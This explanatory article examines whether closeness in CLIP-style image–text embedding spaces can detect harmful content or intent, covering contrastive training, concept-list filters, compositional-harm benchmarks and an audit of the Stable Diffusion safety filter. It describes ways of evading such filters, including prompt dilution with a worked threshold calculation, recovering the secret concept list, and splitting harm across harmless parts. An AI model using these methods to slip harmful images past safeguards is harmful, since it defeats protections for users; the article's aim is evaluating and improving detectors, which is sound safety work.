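# Can geometry in joint image–text embedding spaces reliably signal harmful intent?

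## Joint embedding spaces and how closeness becomes a safety score

A joint embedding space is a single vector space that holds representations of both images and texts, so that software can measure how near a picture lies to a sentence. Each representation is an embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made such spaces common, and image search, image generators, multimodal chatbots and safety filters now use them. Many of these filters flag an image or a prompt because its embedding lies near known harmful material or far from ordinary material. Such a filter is fast and inexpensive to run, and its operator can often extend it to a new subject without training anything. Its reliability depends on what nearness in the space means, which depends on how the developers trained the model.

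### Two encoders and an angle

CLIP has two encoders, neural networks that turn an input into its embedding. One takes images, the other takes texts, and both output vectors of the same length. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls this a dual-tower architecture. Because the towers stay separate until the final comparison, an operator can compute and index image embeddings ahead of time, as *NeoMME* (2026) points out. The drawback is that image and text hardly interact.

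The comparison itself is a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. Because length doesn't affect the similarity, each embedding can be treated as a direction, or a point on a sphere of radius 1 in hundreds of dimensions.

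### The contrastive loss, worked by hand

OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. The training signal came from the pairing alone. Each step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, computed the similarity of every image with every text, and adjusted both networks so that real pairs scored higher than chance ones. A batch of N pairs has N real pairings and N² − N wrong ones. The loss is the number that training drives down, and *Mind the Gap* (2022) writes its image-to-text half like this:

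L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and text j, and τ is a number called the temperature. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the correct text, so the loss is small when that share is near 1. The other half of the loss scores the correct image for each text in the same way, and CLIP averages the two halves.

Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities of about the size that CLIP produces:

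| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bicycle by a wall" | "a man holding a knife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Knife photo | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

CLIP's temperature ended training at 1/100, so dividing by τ turns the first row into 30, 28 and 25. Only the differences between these scores affect the loss, so we can subtract 30 from each to get 0, −2 and −5. Their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.007, which add up to 1.142. The correct caption's share is 1/1.142, or 0.876, and the loss for the dog photo is −log 0.876 = 0.133. The same calculation gives 0.170 for the bicycle photo and 0.025 for the knife photo. The average loss across the three rows is 0.109.

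In the columns, the dog and knife captions are clearly closest to their own photos, with losses of 0.009 and 0.025. The bicycle caption has a similarity of 0.28 with the dog photo and 0.27 with its own, so the correct photo's share drops to 0.26 and the loss rises to 1.349. The column losses average 0.461, and the loss for the whole batch is (0.109 + 0.461)/2 = 0.285. Nearly all of it comes from the bicycle caption. The next training step would mostly turn that caption's embedding towards the bicycle photo and away from the dog photo.

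Temperature controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP started training at τ = 0.07, and at that value the dog photo's correct caption would get a share of 0.45 instead of 0.88, because gaps of a few hundredths would have little effect. At a low temperature, training concentrates on separating the correct match from the closest wrong candidates, which *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (2022) calls hard negatives. Standard training applies one temperature to every pair, though *TeMo* (2026) proposes varying it with the pair's similarity.

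### What the loss leaves open

Adding 0.4 to all nine similarities in the table raises the dog photo's score with its own caption to 0.70, but it leaves every difference between scores unchanged, so the loss stays at exactly 0.285. The lowest mismatched pair in the shifted batch scores 0.64, far above the best true match in the original, at 0.30. A low loss therefore means that matching pairs score higher than the mismatched pairs they are compared with in a batch. It does not determine how good a match a score of 0.30 or 0.64 represents, which a safety threshold has to assume.

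*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent joint encoder from Google whose training adds small penalties on the similarity scores to "calibrate the absolute score distribution for threshold-based tasks". This suggests that contrastive training alone does not produce scores that work with a fixed threshold.

CLIP's loss also doesn't compare images with other images, or texts with other texts. Photos of knives still end up near each other because their captions are alike and training moves each photo towards its caption. Schechter Vera and colleagues added comparisons within each side of the pair to their loss, to stop the two sides from clustering in separate regions. CLIP's images and texts do sit in separate regions, a separation that researchers call the modality gap.

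The calculation includes no measure of harm. If the third photo showed a stabbing and its caption described one, the nine numbers and the loss could be the same. Any information about harm in the space comes from the captions. People tend to describe violent pictures in violent words, so the embeddings of violent pictures end up near those of violent words, and closeness can be expected to carry some signal. But that signal is limited to what captions describe, and captions seldom state what the person posting a picture means to do with it. The training data limits the signal further. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP explains that the company crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images, so the encoders were trained on less of the material a filter has to recognise.

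### Joint encoders in use in 2026

OpenAI's 2021 model, CLIP, remains the default. A listing on Hugging Face, the main public repository of AI models, showed 28.8 million downloads for the larger version of CLIP. A big open reproduction by the non-profit LAION had 398,000, and one of the more popular models in Meta's newer MetaCLIP 2 family had 47,900. Friedman cautions in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that downloads count file retrievals, so these figures show which models developers download, not which ones run in products. OpenAI still lists any deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, as out of scope, and asks for task-specific testing even in constrained settings.

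SigLIP, from Google, is a common alternative to CLIP. It judges separately whether each image and caption match, whereas CLIP compares pairs within a batch, as *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) explains. This makes SigLIP's scores more absolute, but they still measure whether a caption fits a picture. Multimodal language models also use encoders of this family. DeepSeek-VL2, for instance, processes images partly through SigLIP, according to *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026).

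The newest joint encoders no longer use separate towers for images and text. Gemini Embedding 2, which Google made generally available in April 2026 (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026, *Building with Gemini Embedding 2*), maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one space. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*) built it from a multimodal language model, so a picture and a sentence can interact before the model produces a single embedding for both. The core of its training is still a contrastive loss over a batch, with cosine similarity and a temperature.

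### Three ways to turn closeness into a safety score

The oldest way to use CLIP as a filter is to compare images with stored concepts. An operator writes descriptions of forbidden content and stores their embeddings. A new image's score is its highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding, and the filter flags the image if that score passes a threshold. This is ordinary CLIP classification with a different list of labels. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) credits CLIP with enabling filters to recognise unsafe concepts without training on examples of them, but faults such filters for coarse text embeddings and a lack of world knowledge. The filter distributed with the image generator Stable Diffusion is of this type, and the documentation for the software library Bumblebee describes it as CLIP-based.

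The method is still in use, on a larger scale. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses CLIP to build a dataset for training newer safety models. CLIP compares each candidate image with more than 8,480 written descriptions in 55 risk classes and finds the strongest match within each class. The descriptions are of whole scenes because a short category name covers too little. Text prompts can go through the same procedure. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) uses a small extra network to reshape the embedding space for safety, then compares a prompt's CLIP embedding with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts. This extra step suggests that the raw geometry did not separate the two well enough for the method's designers.

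A nearest-neighbour detector compares a new input with a bank of embedded examples instead of with descriptions. The bank contains harmful examples and usually harmless ones too, and the score depends on the few closest to the input. If four of the five nearest are harmful, the score might be 0.8. The operator can respond to a new kind of abuse by adding examples to the bank. *MONET* (2026) reports a manual version of this method, using the image-only encoder DINOv2. After filtering a large image dataset, the team inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of known sexual or otherwise unsafe images and found nothing further to remove. This is reassuring about images that resemble the known ones, but the dataset could still contain other kinds of harmful images, which would lie elsewhere in the embedding space.

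Detectors that measure distance from ordinary inputs need no harmful examples. In the simplest version, an operator averages the embeddings of many harmless inputs and flags any input whose embedding points too far from the average. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, argue that one average is a poor summary because CLIP embeddings form many clusters of uneven density. A detector with a single centre gives a low score to anything rare, and so treats unusual inputs as abnormal. The researchers instead fit a mixture of clusters on the sphere and score an input by how well it fits any of them. This score still measures how ordinary an input is, so it can flag a photo that is strange but harmless.

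In newer moderation systems, a multimodal language model often makes the decision after reading a written policy. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) uses one of these models, LlavaGuard, as an independent check, but takes its dataset's safety labels from two older classifiers, one of which, Q16, runs on CLIP embeddings. Vendors disclose little about the filters on commercial image editors. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) showed that the owner of a photo, with no access to those filters, could nudge it towards forbidden concepts in the embedding spaces of open encoders. Editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI then refused to alter the photo more than 88% of the time, which is indirect evidence that the commercial filters respond to much the same directions.

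### What every such detector takes for granted

A cosine similarity becomes evidence of harm only with the help of assumptions that the training does not guarantee:

- Closeness means shared meaning, even between a picture and a sentence. A filter that compares uploads with written descriptions cannot do without this. Contrastive training supports it for ranking captions against one another, which is a weaker property.
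- A given score means the same thing everywhere. One threshold for all inputs and all concepts presupposes it, and so does carrying a threshold over from one encoder to another. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 60 CLIP models and found that enlarging the text encoder alone spread embeddings more evenly over the sphere while weakening the alignment of matching images and texts.
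- Neighbours are alike. A bank of examples is useful only if the items nearest to an input resemble it in the respect that matters, and an image of a toy gun may resemble a real one in every respect but that.
- The embedding reflects what the image depicts. Anyone who can move the embedding while people still see the same picture, or who can sway it by writing words into the picture, can get past all three kinds of detector.
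- Harm occupies a region of the space. A threshold around one reference point marks off a cap on the sphere, and a list of concepts marks off a patchwork of caps. At a similarity of 0.30 such a cap reaches about 73 degrees from its centre, most of the way to a right angle, so it takes in a great deal.

The last assumption is plausible when the harm is visible, as in gore, but much less plausible when the harm depends on someone's purpose. A photograph of a kitchen knife can illustrate a recipe or accompany a threat, and an image encoder gives it the same embedding in both cases.

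## Deciding what to detect: harmful content, combined meaning and intent

"Harmful" can describe content, combined meaning or intent, and anyone building a detector has to decide which of these it should detect. Content is the simplest case, where the image itself shows something harmful, such as a stabbing. Combined meaning matters when an image and a text are each harmless alone but harmful together. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking how to serve a dish, which is an ordinary question about a photo of fresh food but a dangerous one about a photo of spoiled food. Intent is what a person wants to do, and it might not show in either the image or the text.

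An image encoder alone can help detect only harmful content, because a photo of a kitchen knife has the same embedding whatever request comes with it. A detector that also uses the text can, in principle, detect harmful combined meaning. It may still be unable to detect intent, because a cook and a would-be attacker can send the same photo with the same question about sharpening the knife, and no function of the image and the text can tell those two people apart. A detector can pick up intent only when there is evidence of it in the wording or outside the message, such as in an account's history.

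Zhang and colleagues built a test like the knife example from 198 photos, pairing each photo with one harmless request and one harmful one. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. Because each photo appears with both kinds of request, a detector that uses only the photo must get 0.5, the same as guessing. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on the internal states of a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The AUROC was 0.9390 with the photo and 0.9645 with a blank gray canvas in its place. The classifiers could detect the harmful requests from their wording, even in pairs without any term from an 80-word list of hazards, so this kind of harm calls for a text filter.

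### Why an image score plus a text score is not enough

A combined detector can score the image and the text separately, add the scores and apply a threshold. This works when either the image or the text is plainly harmful, but it can't work when the harm lies in certain combinations of the two.

Take two photos of a traffic light, one showing red to drivers and one showing green, and two messages, one from a driver and one from a pedestrian. Driving through is dangerous at red and fine at green. Walking across in front of the cars is fine when drivers have red and dangerous when they have green. With some invented scores for each photo and message, the totals are:

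| | "Driving through now" (0.4) | "Walking across now" (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Red for drivers (0.3) | 0.7, harmful | 0.5, harmless |
| Green for drivers (0.1) | 0.5, harmless | 0.3, harmful |

A threshold low enough to catch the 0.3 also flags both harmless pairs. Other scores would not help. Write f for the image score and g for the text score, and add up the two harmful pairs and the two harmless pairs:

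harmful: [f(red) + g(drive)] + [f(green) + g(walk)]

harmless: [f(red) + g(walk)] + [f(green) + g(drive)]

Both lines contain the same four terms, so they are equal. If a threshold t separated the pairs, each harmful pair would score above t and each harmless pair at or below it. The first line would then exceed 2t and the second would not, which is impossible for equal sums.

The proof makes no assumption about where f and g come from, so a better encoder or more training data can't get around it. Some other common ways of combining two scores, such as taking the larger one or multiplying positive scores, also fail. The same argument rules out any method in which the combined score never falls when either part's score rises. If the red photo scores at least as high as the green one, then red with "walking" scores at least as high as green with "walking", so a detector that catches the harmful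 green pair also flags the harmless red one. If the green photo scores higher, a detector that catches the harmful pair of red with "driving" also flags the harmless pair of green with "driving".

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its output is the sum of a text part and an image part. They point out that a linear classifier trained on the two embeddings joined end to end is additive, because its weighted sum separates into those two parts. This is easy to overlook with CLIP embeddings because the classifier receives both inputs. They tested a linear model and a small neural network on artificial data whose label depended on whether the dot product of two vectors was positive. The linear model got 52.8% right, close to guessing, and the neural network got 99.0%.

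Their paper also offers a check for any finished detector. The builder scores every image in the test set with every text, then replaces each pair's score with its image's average plus its text's average, minus the overall average. If accuracy barely changes, the detector was not using combinations of image and text. Hessel and Lee ran this check on seven tasks built from social media posts and often found little or no loss in accuracy, even for models that can use combinations. So an additive detector may do well on ordinary data and still miss harm that arises only from the image and text together.

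The proof requires two harmful pairs that cross. If only one of the four combinations is harmful, addition works. For example, a hazardous scene and a request to act could each score one point, with the threshold set at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues built a second test with this structure, pairing safe and hazardous scenes with requests either to describe the scene or to act in it. A rule that reads only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Classifiers on Qwen3-VL-8B's joint states did so in 95.8% of groups, and classifiers on separately encoded images and texts, which are additive, did so in 93.0%. A builder should therefore ask whether an image that makes one message harmful can make another message safe. If it can't, two separate scores may work well.

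### Cosine similarity measures agreement

Cosine similarity is not additive, because it multiplies the entries of the two embeddings before summing. If the red light and "driving through now" both had the embedding (1, 0), and the green light and "walking across now" both had (0, 1), the harmful pairs would score 1 and the harmless pairs 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

CLIP's training pulls images towards their captions, so a photo of a red traffic light ends up near the text "a red traffic light", which is a harmless pair. The similarity score measures how well the text describes the picture. An accurate news caption scores high with a photo of a shooting, and so does an accurate recipe title with a photo of soup. Texts about something other than what the image shows score low, and these include many innocent questions. Harmful pairs therefore have no fixed place on this scale.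 A builder could fit new weights to the products of the image and text features, using pairs that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, but the notion of harm would then come from the labels rather than from CLIP's geometry.

### What a perfect encoder could not represent

Even as a measure of agreement, a single cosine may have limits that no training can remove. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, tried to prove this. They assume perfect encoders, free to put every image and text wherever on the sphere would be best, and set four conditions for an ideal space:

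- Concepts: an image must be closer to the name of something it shows than to the name of something it doesn't. Two images of the same object must be closer to each other than to an image of another object.
- Attribute binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which object: a red car with a black ball must not have the same embedding as a black car with a red ball.
- Spatial relations: moving an object, or swapping "above" for "below", must change the embedding, and images that share an arrangement must be closer than images that don't.
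- Negation: "not a cat" must be far from "a cat" and from pictures of cats. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" must be closer to each other than "a cat" and "a dog" are, because so many things fit both.

The contradiction starts with pictures of two objects. The best embedding for a picture of a car and a ball, on their account, is as close as possible to "car" and "ball" and as far as possible from everything else. If the embeddings of all concepts add up to roughly zero, the best position is the direction of car + ball. Next come the colours. Since a red car must stay close to other cars, redness can only be a small shift, and for objects with no particular link to red the shift is the same. Up to its overall length, the embedding of a red car with a black ball is then

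(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p · red + q · black

where δ, p and q are numbers that set the size of the shifts. Swapping the colours leaves the sum unchanged, so the two pictures get identical embeddings. For a filter this would mean, for instance, that a real gun beside a toy knife looks the same as a toy gun beside a real knife.

Negation fails for a different reason, because the conditions force "not x" to be the exact opposite of x. Reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" would be no closer than "a cat" and "a dog". For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues derive that pulling together two pictures that share a location pushes apart two that share a relation. They claim in the abstract that no two of the four abilities are possible at once, but they prove only that the first condition conflicts with each of the other three.

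The binding proof also assumes more than its conditions state. The first condition requires only that things in the picture score above things that are absent, but the proof picks the single position that maximises the difference. An encoder could add a small component that records which object is red and still satisfy all of those inequalities. Real CLIP embeddings don't sum to zero either, because they cluster in part of the sphere. There is also direct evidence that CLIP keeps information about which attribute belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers can recover these pairings from image embeddings alone, and from text embeddings alone. The information is lost when cosine similarity is used to compare an image embedding with a text embedding. A classifier trained on image embeddings could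 therefore tell the real gun from the toy where a comparison with written descriptions would not.

The comparison does fail in practice. Kang and colleagues tested one version of CLIP on attribute binding, and it scored 20.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Their fix uses more of the encoders' output. It fills a table with the cosine similarities between the embedding of each word piece in the text and 197 image embeddings, one for each of 196 patches and one summarizing the image. It then overwrites the rows for words like "above" or "left of" with fixed patterns, because those words have no visible counterpart, and a small neural network computes a score from the table. After training on captioned photos, the method raised the binding score to 39.9% and a spatial score from 30.5% to 63.7%. Negation improved less, from 41.5% to 48.6%. The method requires storing 197 embeddings per image instead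 of one, and its score still measures only whether a caption is correct.

An earlier, broader-sounding impossibility result matters less to a filter. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, asked whether a CLIP-like space could be logically complete, meaning that every true description has a similarity of exactly 1 with its image and every false one exactly −1. "A cat or a dog" is true of a cat photo and of a dog photo, so the embeddings of both photos must point in the same direction as that sentence's embedding. Repeating the argument shows that the embeddings of all images and descriptions must point that way too. But "a dog" is false of the cat photo, so their embeddings must also point in opposite directions, which is impossible. Brody left open what happens if a similarity close to 1 is good enough. A filter only needs scores on the right side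 of a threshold, so the orderings that Kang and colleagues require are nearer to its situation. Brody also suggested using CLIP to recognise basic categories and ordinary software to combine the results with "and", "or" and "not", and this suggestion does apply to filters.

### Negation and the case for separable regions

Safety policies contain many exceptions, such as "weapons, but not in a museum", so a filter that stores written concepts needs to handle negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) explain why CLIP tends to ignore "not". Few captions mention what a picture lacks, and a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so the model can reach a low loss by attending to the nouns. As a result, a policy entry that excludes museums may match museum photos better than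 an entry that doesn't mention museums.

Yet the text encoder does represent the difference. Sammani and colleagues used a language model to negate 4,000 captions, and a linear classifier on a middle layer of the encoder distinguished them from the originals at least 99% of the time. They then shifted the encoder's internal states along the direction the classifier had found. On simple queries against 25,000 photos, this raised the share of top results that a judging model accepted from 44.9% to 54.3%, slightly above the share for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples. The judging model still rejected nearly half of the top results.

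Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, make the most direct case that the geometry is sound. Using CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photos in 100 everyday categories, they report that images of one category have high similarity to each other and form compact regions, separate enough for one threshold to say what lies inside. They treat "A but not N" as the part of the sphere that is close to A and far from N. If e_A and e_N are the two text embeddings, θ is the angle between them and α is the radius of each region, the method scores images against the direction

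d = [sin(α + θ/2) e_A − sin(α − θ/2) e_N] / sin θ

With θ at 40 degrees and a similarity threshold of 0.9, α is about 26 degrees and d is 1.12 e_A − 0.16 e_N. The search direction is then about 6 degrees from A, on the side away from N. The method needs no retraining, only a language model to split the query in two. On ordinary queries against a standard photo collection, CLIP put the right image among its top five results 54.8% of the time. On queries with a negation, it did so 47.9% of the time, and the method raised this to 55.1%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the benchmark marks only one image as correct for each query, though Sammani and colleagues observe that several may fit.

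Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also claim to prove that no single vector can represent a negation. Their argument shows that a vector for "not a cat" could not have a positive cut-off. They treat this as a contradiction, but a cut-off can be negative. If a vector for "cat" and a cut-off separate cats from everything else, as the paper's account of compact regions implies, then reversing the signs of both picks out everything else. Their own method also ends by scoring with one vector. Its success is good evidence that embeddings can support detectors of visible content, including some exceptions. But the method relies on regions for things like dogs and grass, and the paper gives no reason to expect that a purpose would also occupy a compact region.

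### Harm that appears only in combination

Since 2025, several groups have built tests in which every part is harmless alone. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) used two annotators, who judged each image and each prompt separately and then in combination, and kept only the examples on which they agreed on every judgment. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) describes a similar check in which one language model answers the question without the image and a second inspects the question and answer for danger.

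Models are much worse at judging an image and text together than at judging either alone. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study with 8,187 examples, found that models often judge a lone image or text correctly more than 90% of the time, but only between 20% and 55% of the time when they have to combine the two. In 34% of the errors on combined inputs, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly on their own. *MSTS* (2025) found a similar pattern with 400 unsafe image–text prompts, which drew unsafe responses from two models more often than equivalent text-only prompts did.

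Images that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a series showing scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Anyone who can post several images at once can exploit a filter that checks them one at a time. Even when the images were merged into one, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 16% of the harmful series. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 caught under 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% but also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless series, so its high catch rate was partly due to over-flagging. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task caught 92% and wrongly flagged about 10%, on test examples from the same source as its training data.

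Generators that accept text, images, sound and video at once give an attacker more parts to combine. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) assembled 11,024 harmful requests for such systems, 1,450 of them made up entirely of harmless parts. An attacker would need only an ordinary account to submit requests like these, and the commercial service Seedance 2.0 produced the intended harmful output for 34% of the full set. Two safety models that take in every type of input caught 61% and 72% of the requests. When the researchers hid one harmful part among more and more harmless ones, detection fell from 79% to 60% for one model and from 73% to 56% for the other. An embedding filter that averages over the parts of a message would have the same weakness, because each harmless part pulls the average away from the harmful reference point.

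Jiang and colleagues then trained a detector to rate a whole request as riskier than its riskiest part whenever harmless parts combine into something harmful. It caught 86% of these requests and flagged 8.6% of harmless controls, compared with 10.2% and 24.0% for the two existing models.

High scores on tests of combined harm need checking, because a model can often find the answer without combining the image and text. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, warn that safety behaviour can follow the image or the text alone. MSSBench, a widely used test, pairs one request with a safe and an unsafe scene, but its unsafe photos are larger. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that a rule using only image size labels 82.3% of its chat cases correctly, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models they tested. On another test, HoliSafe, the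 best of fourteen open models reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the image removed. This is less surprising because HoliSafe includes cases where the text is openly unsafe (*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026).

Shortcuts like these don't transfer. When Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MSSBench and tested them on a similar benchmark, or did the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Barrios and Barrios built a corrected set of 88 scene pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 still judged 92.0% of those cases correctly, so at least one current model can weigh a scene and a request together.

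## Comparing an image with a list of forbidden concepts

Stability AI publicly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, with a filter that compares every finished image with a short list of stored concepts. The developers published the filter's code but kept the list secret. By October, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) had worked out nearly the whole list in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, so outsiders can examine this filter more closely than most.

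### The Stable Diffusion filter, step by step

The filter ignores the prompt and checks only the image, after the generator has finished it. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers. The code, which Hugging Face (2023) distributes, then computes a score for each of 17 stored concepts:

score = cos(image, concept) − threshold + adjustment

Each concept is a text embedding with its own threshold, and the adjustment is normally 0. If any of the 17 scores is above 0, the software replaces the image with a black one.

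Before this step, the code compares the image with three special concepts, all of which describe young children. If any of them matches, the adjustment becomes 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by that amount. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19. Its score is normally −0.005 and it passes, but if a special concept also matches, the score is 0.005 and the filter blocks it. A special concept can't block an image by itself. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has this adjustment the wrong way round, though their main text describes it correctly.)

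The 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, which correspond to angles of 77 to 80 degrees from the stored concept. Lowering a threshold by 0.01 moves the boundary by little more than half a degree. The developers set each concept's threshold by hand because the same similarity can be a strong match for one concept and a weak match for another. They published no evidence that the values work. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the filter's documentation, has "More information needed" under training data, testing and results.

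### What the audit found

Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly because CLIP is public and always gives the same text the same embedding, so a correct guess has a similarity of 1 with the stored concept. Near misses also helped, since related words have similar embeddings. Anyone with the filter's files could have done the same, as checking the whole word list took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for under a dollar. A list that LAION had published elsewhere later confirmed the results and supplied the missing entries. For one of these, the researchers' best guess had a similarity of 0.93 but named a person where the real concept named a child. Two short texts can therefore have a very high similarity and still differ in a way that matters to a safety policy.

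All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the filter let through the violent and gory images that the researchers generated. It also let through violent images of children, because the special concepts only make the filter stricter about sexual content. These failures came from the list rather than the geometry, since a filter of this kind allows anything its list omits, however well the embeddings work.

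The audit also found that the filter blocked harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 generated pictures of one politician in swimwear, although none was sexually explicit. It blocked none when the researchers instead asked for another politician, an actress, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman. With only 15 attempts, the true rate for the first politician could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four fifths. But the contrast suggests that CLIP had placed his pictures near a sexual concept for reasons unrelated to what they showed. Some abstract images also matched a forbidden concept, and Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* describes getting a black square instead of a picture of dolphins.

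False matches add up as a list grows, because one is enough to block an image. If each of 17 concepts wrongly matched a different 0.5% of harmless images, the list would block 8.5% of them. Boykis, who has worked in content moderation, expects the list to become very long.

Keeping the concepts secret did little for security. According to *sd nsfw*, a copy of the model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the developers hid them to make reverse-engineering less likely. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they also wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit material. That is a reasonable aim, but the secrecy also kept companies that built on the filter from learning that it did not cover violence.

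### What became of the filter

Later versions of Stable Diffusion mostly dropped the filter. Protect AI's listing of the change history for a Stable Diffusion 2 repository includes an entry for disabling it. A user of version 2.1 asked how to turn it on in the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* Another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, confirms that Hugging Face's software for the later SDXL model leaves the filter out, though users can add it back. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* still lists a safety checker, required by default, for the Safe Stable Diffusion variant.

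*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) does not use the filter to evaluate images because it blocked too many harmless ones, but describes it as suitable for warning users. That is a fair description of its role in open software, where people who run the model on their own computers can remove the filter. It protects those who would rather not see explicit images but does not stop people who want to make them. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can enforce the filter, so the main question there is whether users can get around it.

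### Dilution

Rando and colleagues bypassed the filter with a simple method they call prompt dilution. The user asks for a picture in which the forbidden content is only one detail among many harmless ones. Any user of the generator could do this without knowing the secret list. In one case, about half of the explicit images made this way passed the filter. Dilution works because one embedding has to summarise the whole picture, including the harmless parts.

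An idealised calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a picture has n parts, each with an embedding of length 1, and the parts are unrelated, so their embeddings are at right angles to each other. Let the picture's embedding be the average of the parts:

m = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Let p₁ be the harmful part, and let the stored concept point in the same direction. The dot product of m and p₁ is 1/n, because every other part contributes 0. By Pythagoras, the sum of the parts has length √n, so m has length √n/n = 1/√n. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by this length:

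cos(m, p₁) = (1/n)/(1/√n) = 1/√n

Real similarities between images and texts are much lower than 1 even before dilution. If the harmful part alone has a similarity of 0.30 to the stored text, and the other parts are at right angles to that text, the diluted similarity is 0.30/√n.

| Equal parts in the picture | Similarity to the harmful part | Similarity to a text that starts at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
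| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.19, typical of the Stable Diffusion filter, two harmless parts are enough for the picture to pass.

CLIP's image encoder does more than average an image's regions, and it may give a large or striking object more weight than the background. If the harmful part has twice the weight of each of three others, its similarity is 2/√7, or 0.76, instead of 0.50. Unrelated pictures in CLIP's space also tend to have a positive similarity. If every pair of parts has a similarity of 0.5, a four-part picture has a similarity of 0.79 to its harmful part. An unrelated picture now scores 0.5, however, so the threshold has to be higher as well. The four-part picture's score is 58% of the way from an unrelated picture's score to a fully harmful one's, compared with 50% in the idealised case.

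Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the picture into parts and checking each separately. This undoes the dilution but gives the filter more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless pictures with ten parts. Separate checks would also miss harm that arises from how the parts combine. Rando and colleagues also suggest retraining CLIP so that explicit content carries more weight in the embedding, as in the 2/√7 example, and checking the prompt, since a diluted request may still describe the forbidden content in words.

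### Comparing the image with its prompt

A filter can use the prompt in another way, by checking whether the image is more harmful than what the user asked for. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, a Google study, give the example of a prompt about someone venting frustration that produced an image with blood spatter. They call this harm amplification. One of their three ways to measure it needs only CLIP and a list of words for each type of harm. The harm level H of an image or a prompt is its average cosine similarity to the K words on the list:

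H(x) = (1/K) Σₖ cos(x, hₖ)

The method flags amplification when H(image) − H(prompt) exceeds a threshold. The researchers used 15 words for violence and 15 for sexual content, some of which came from the list that Rando and colleagues had recovered.

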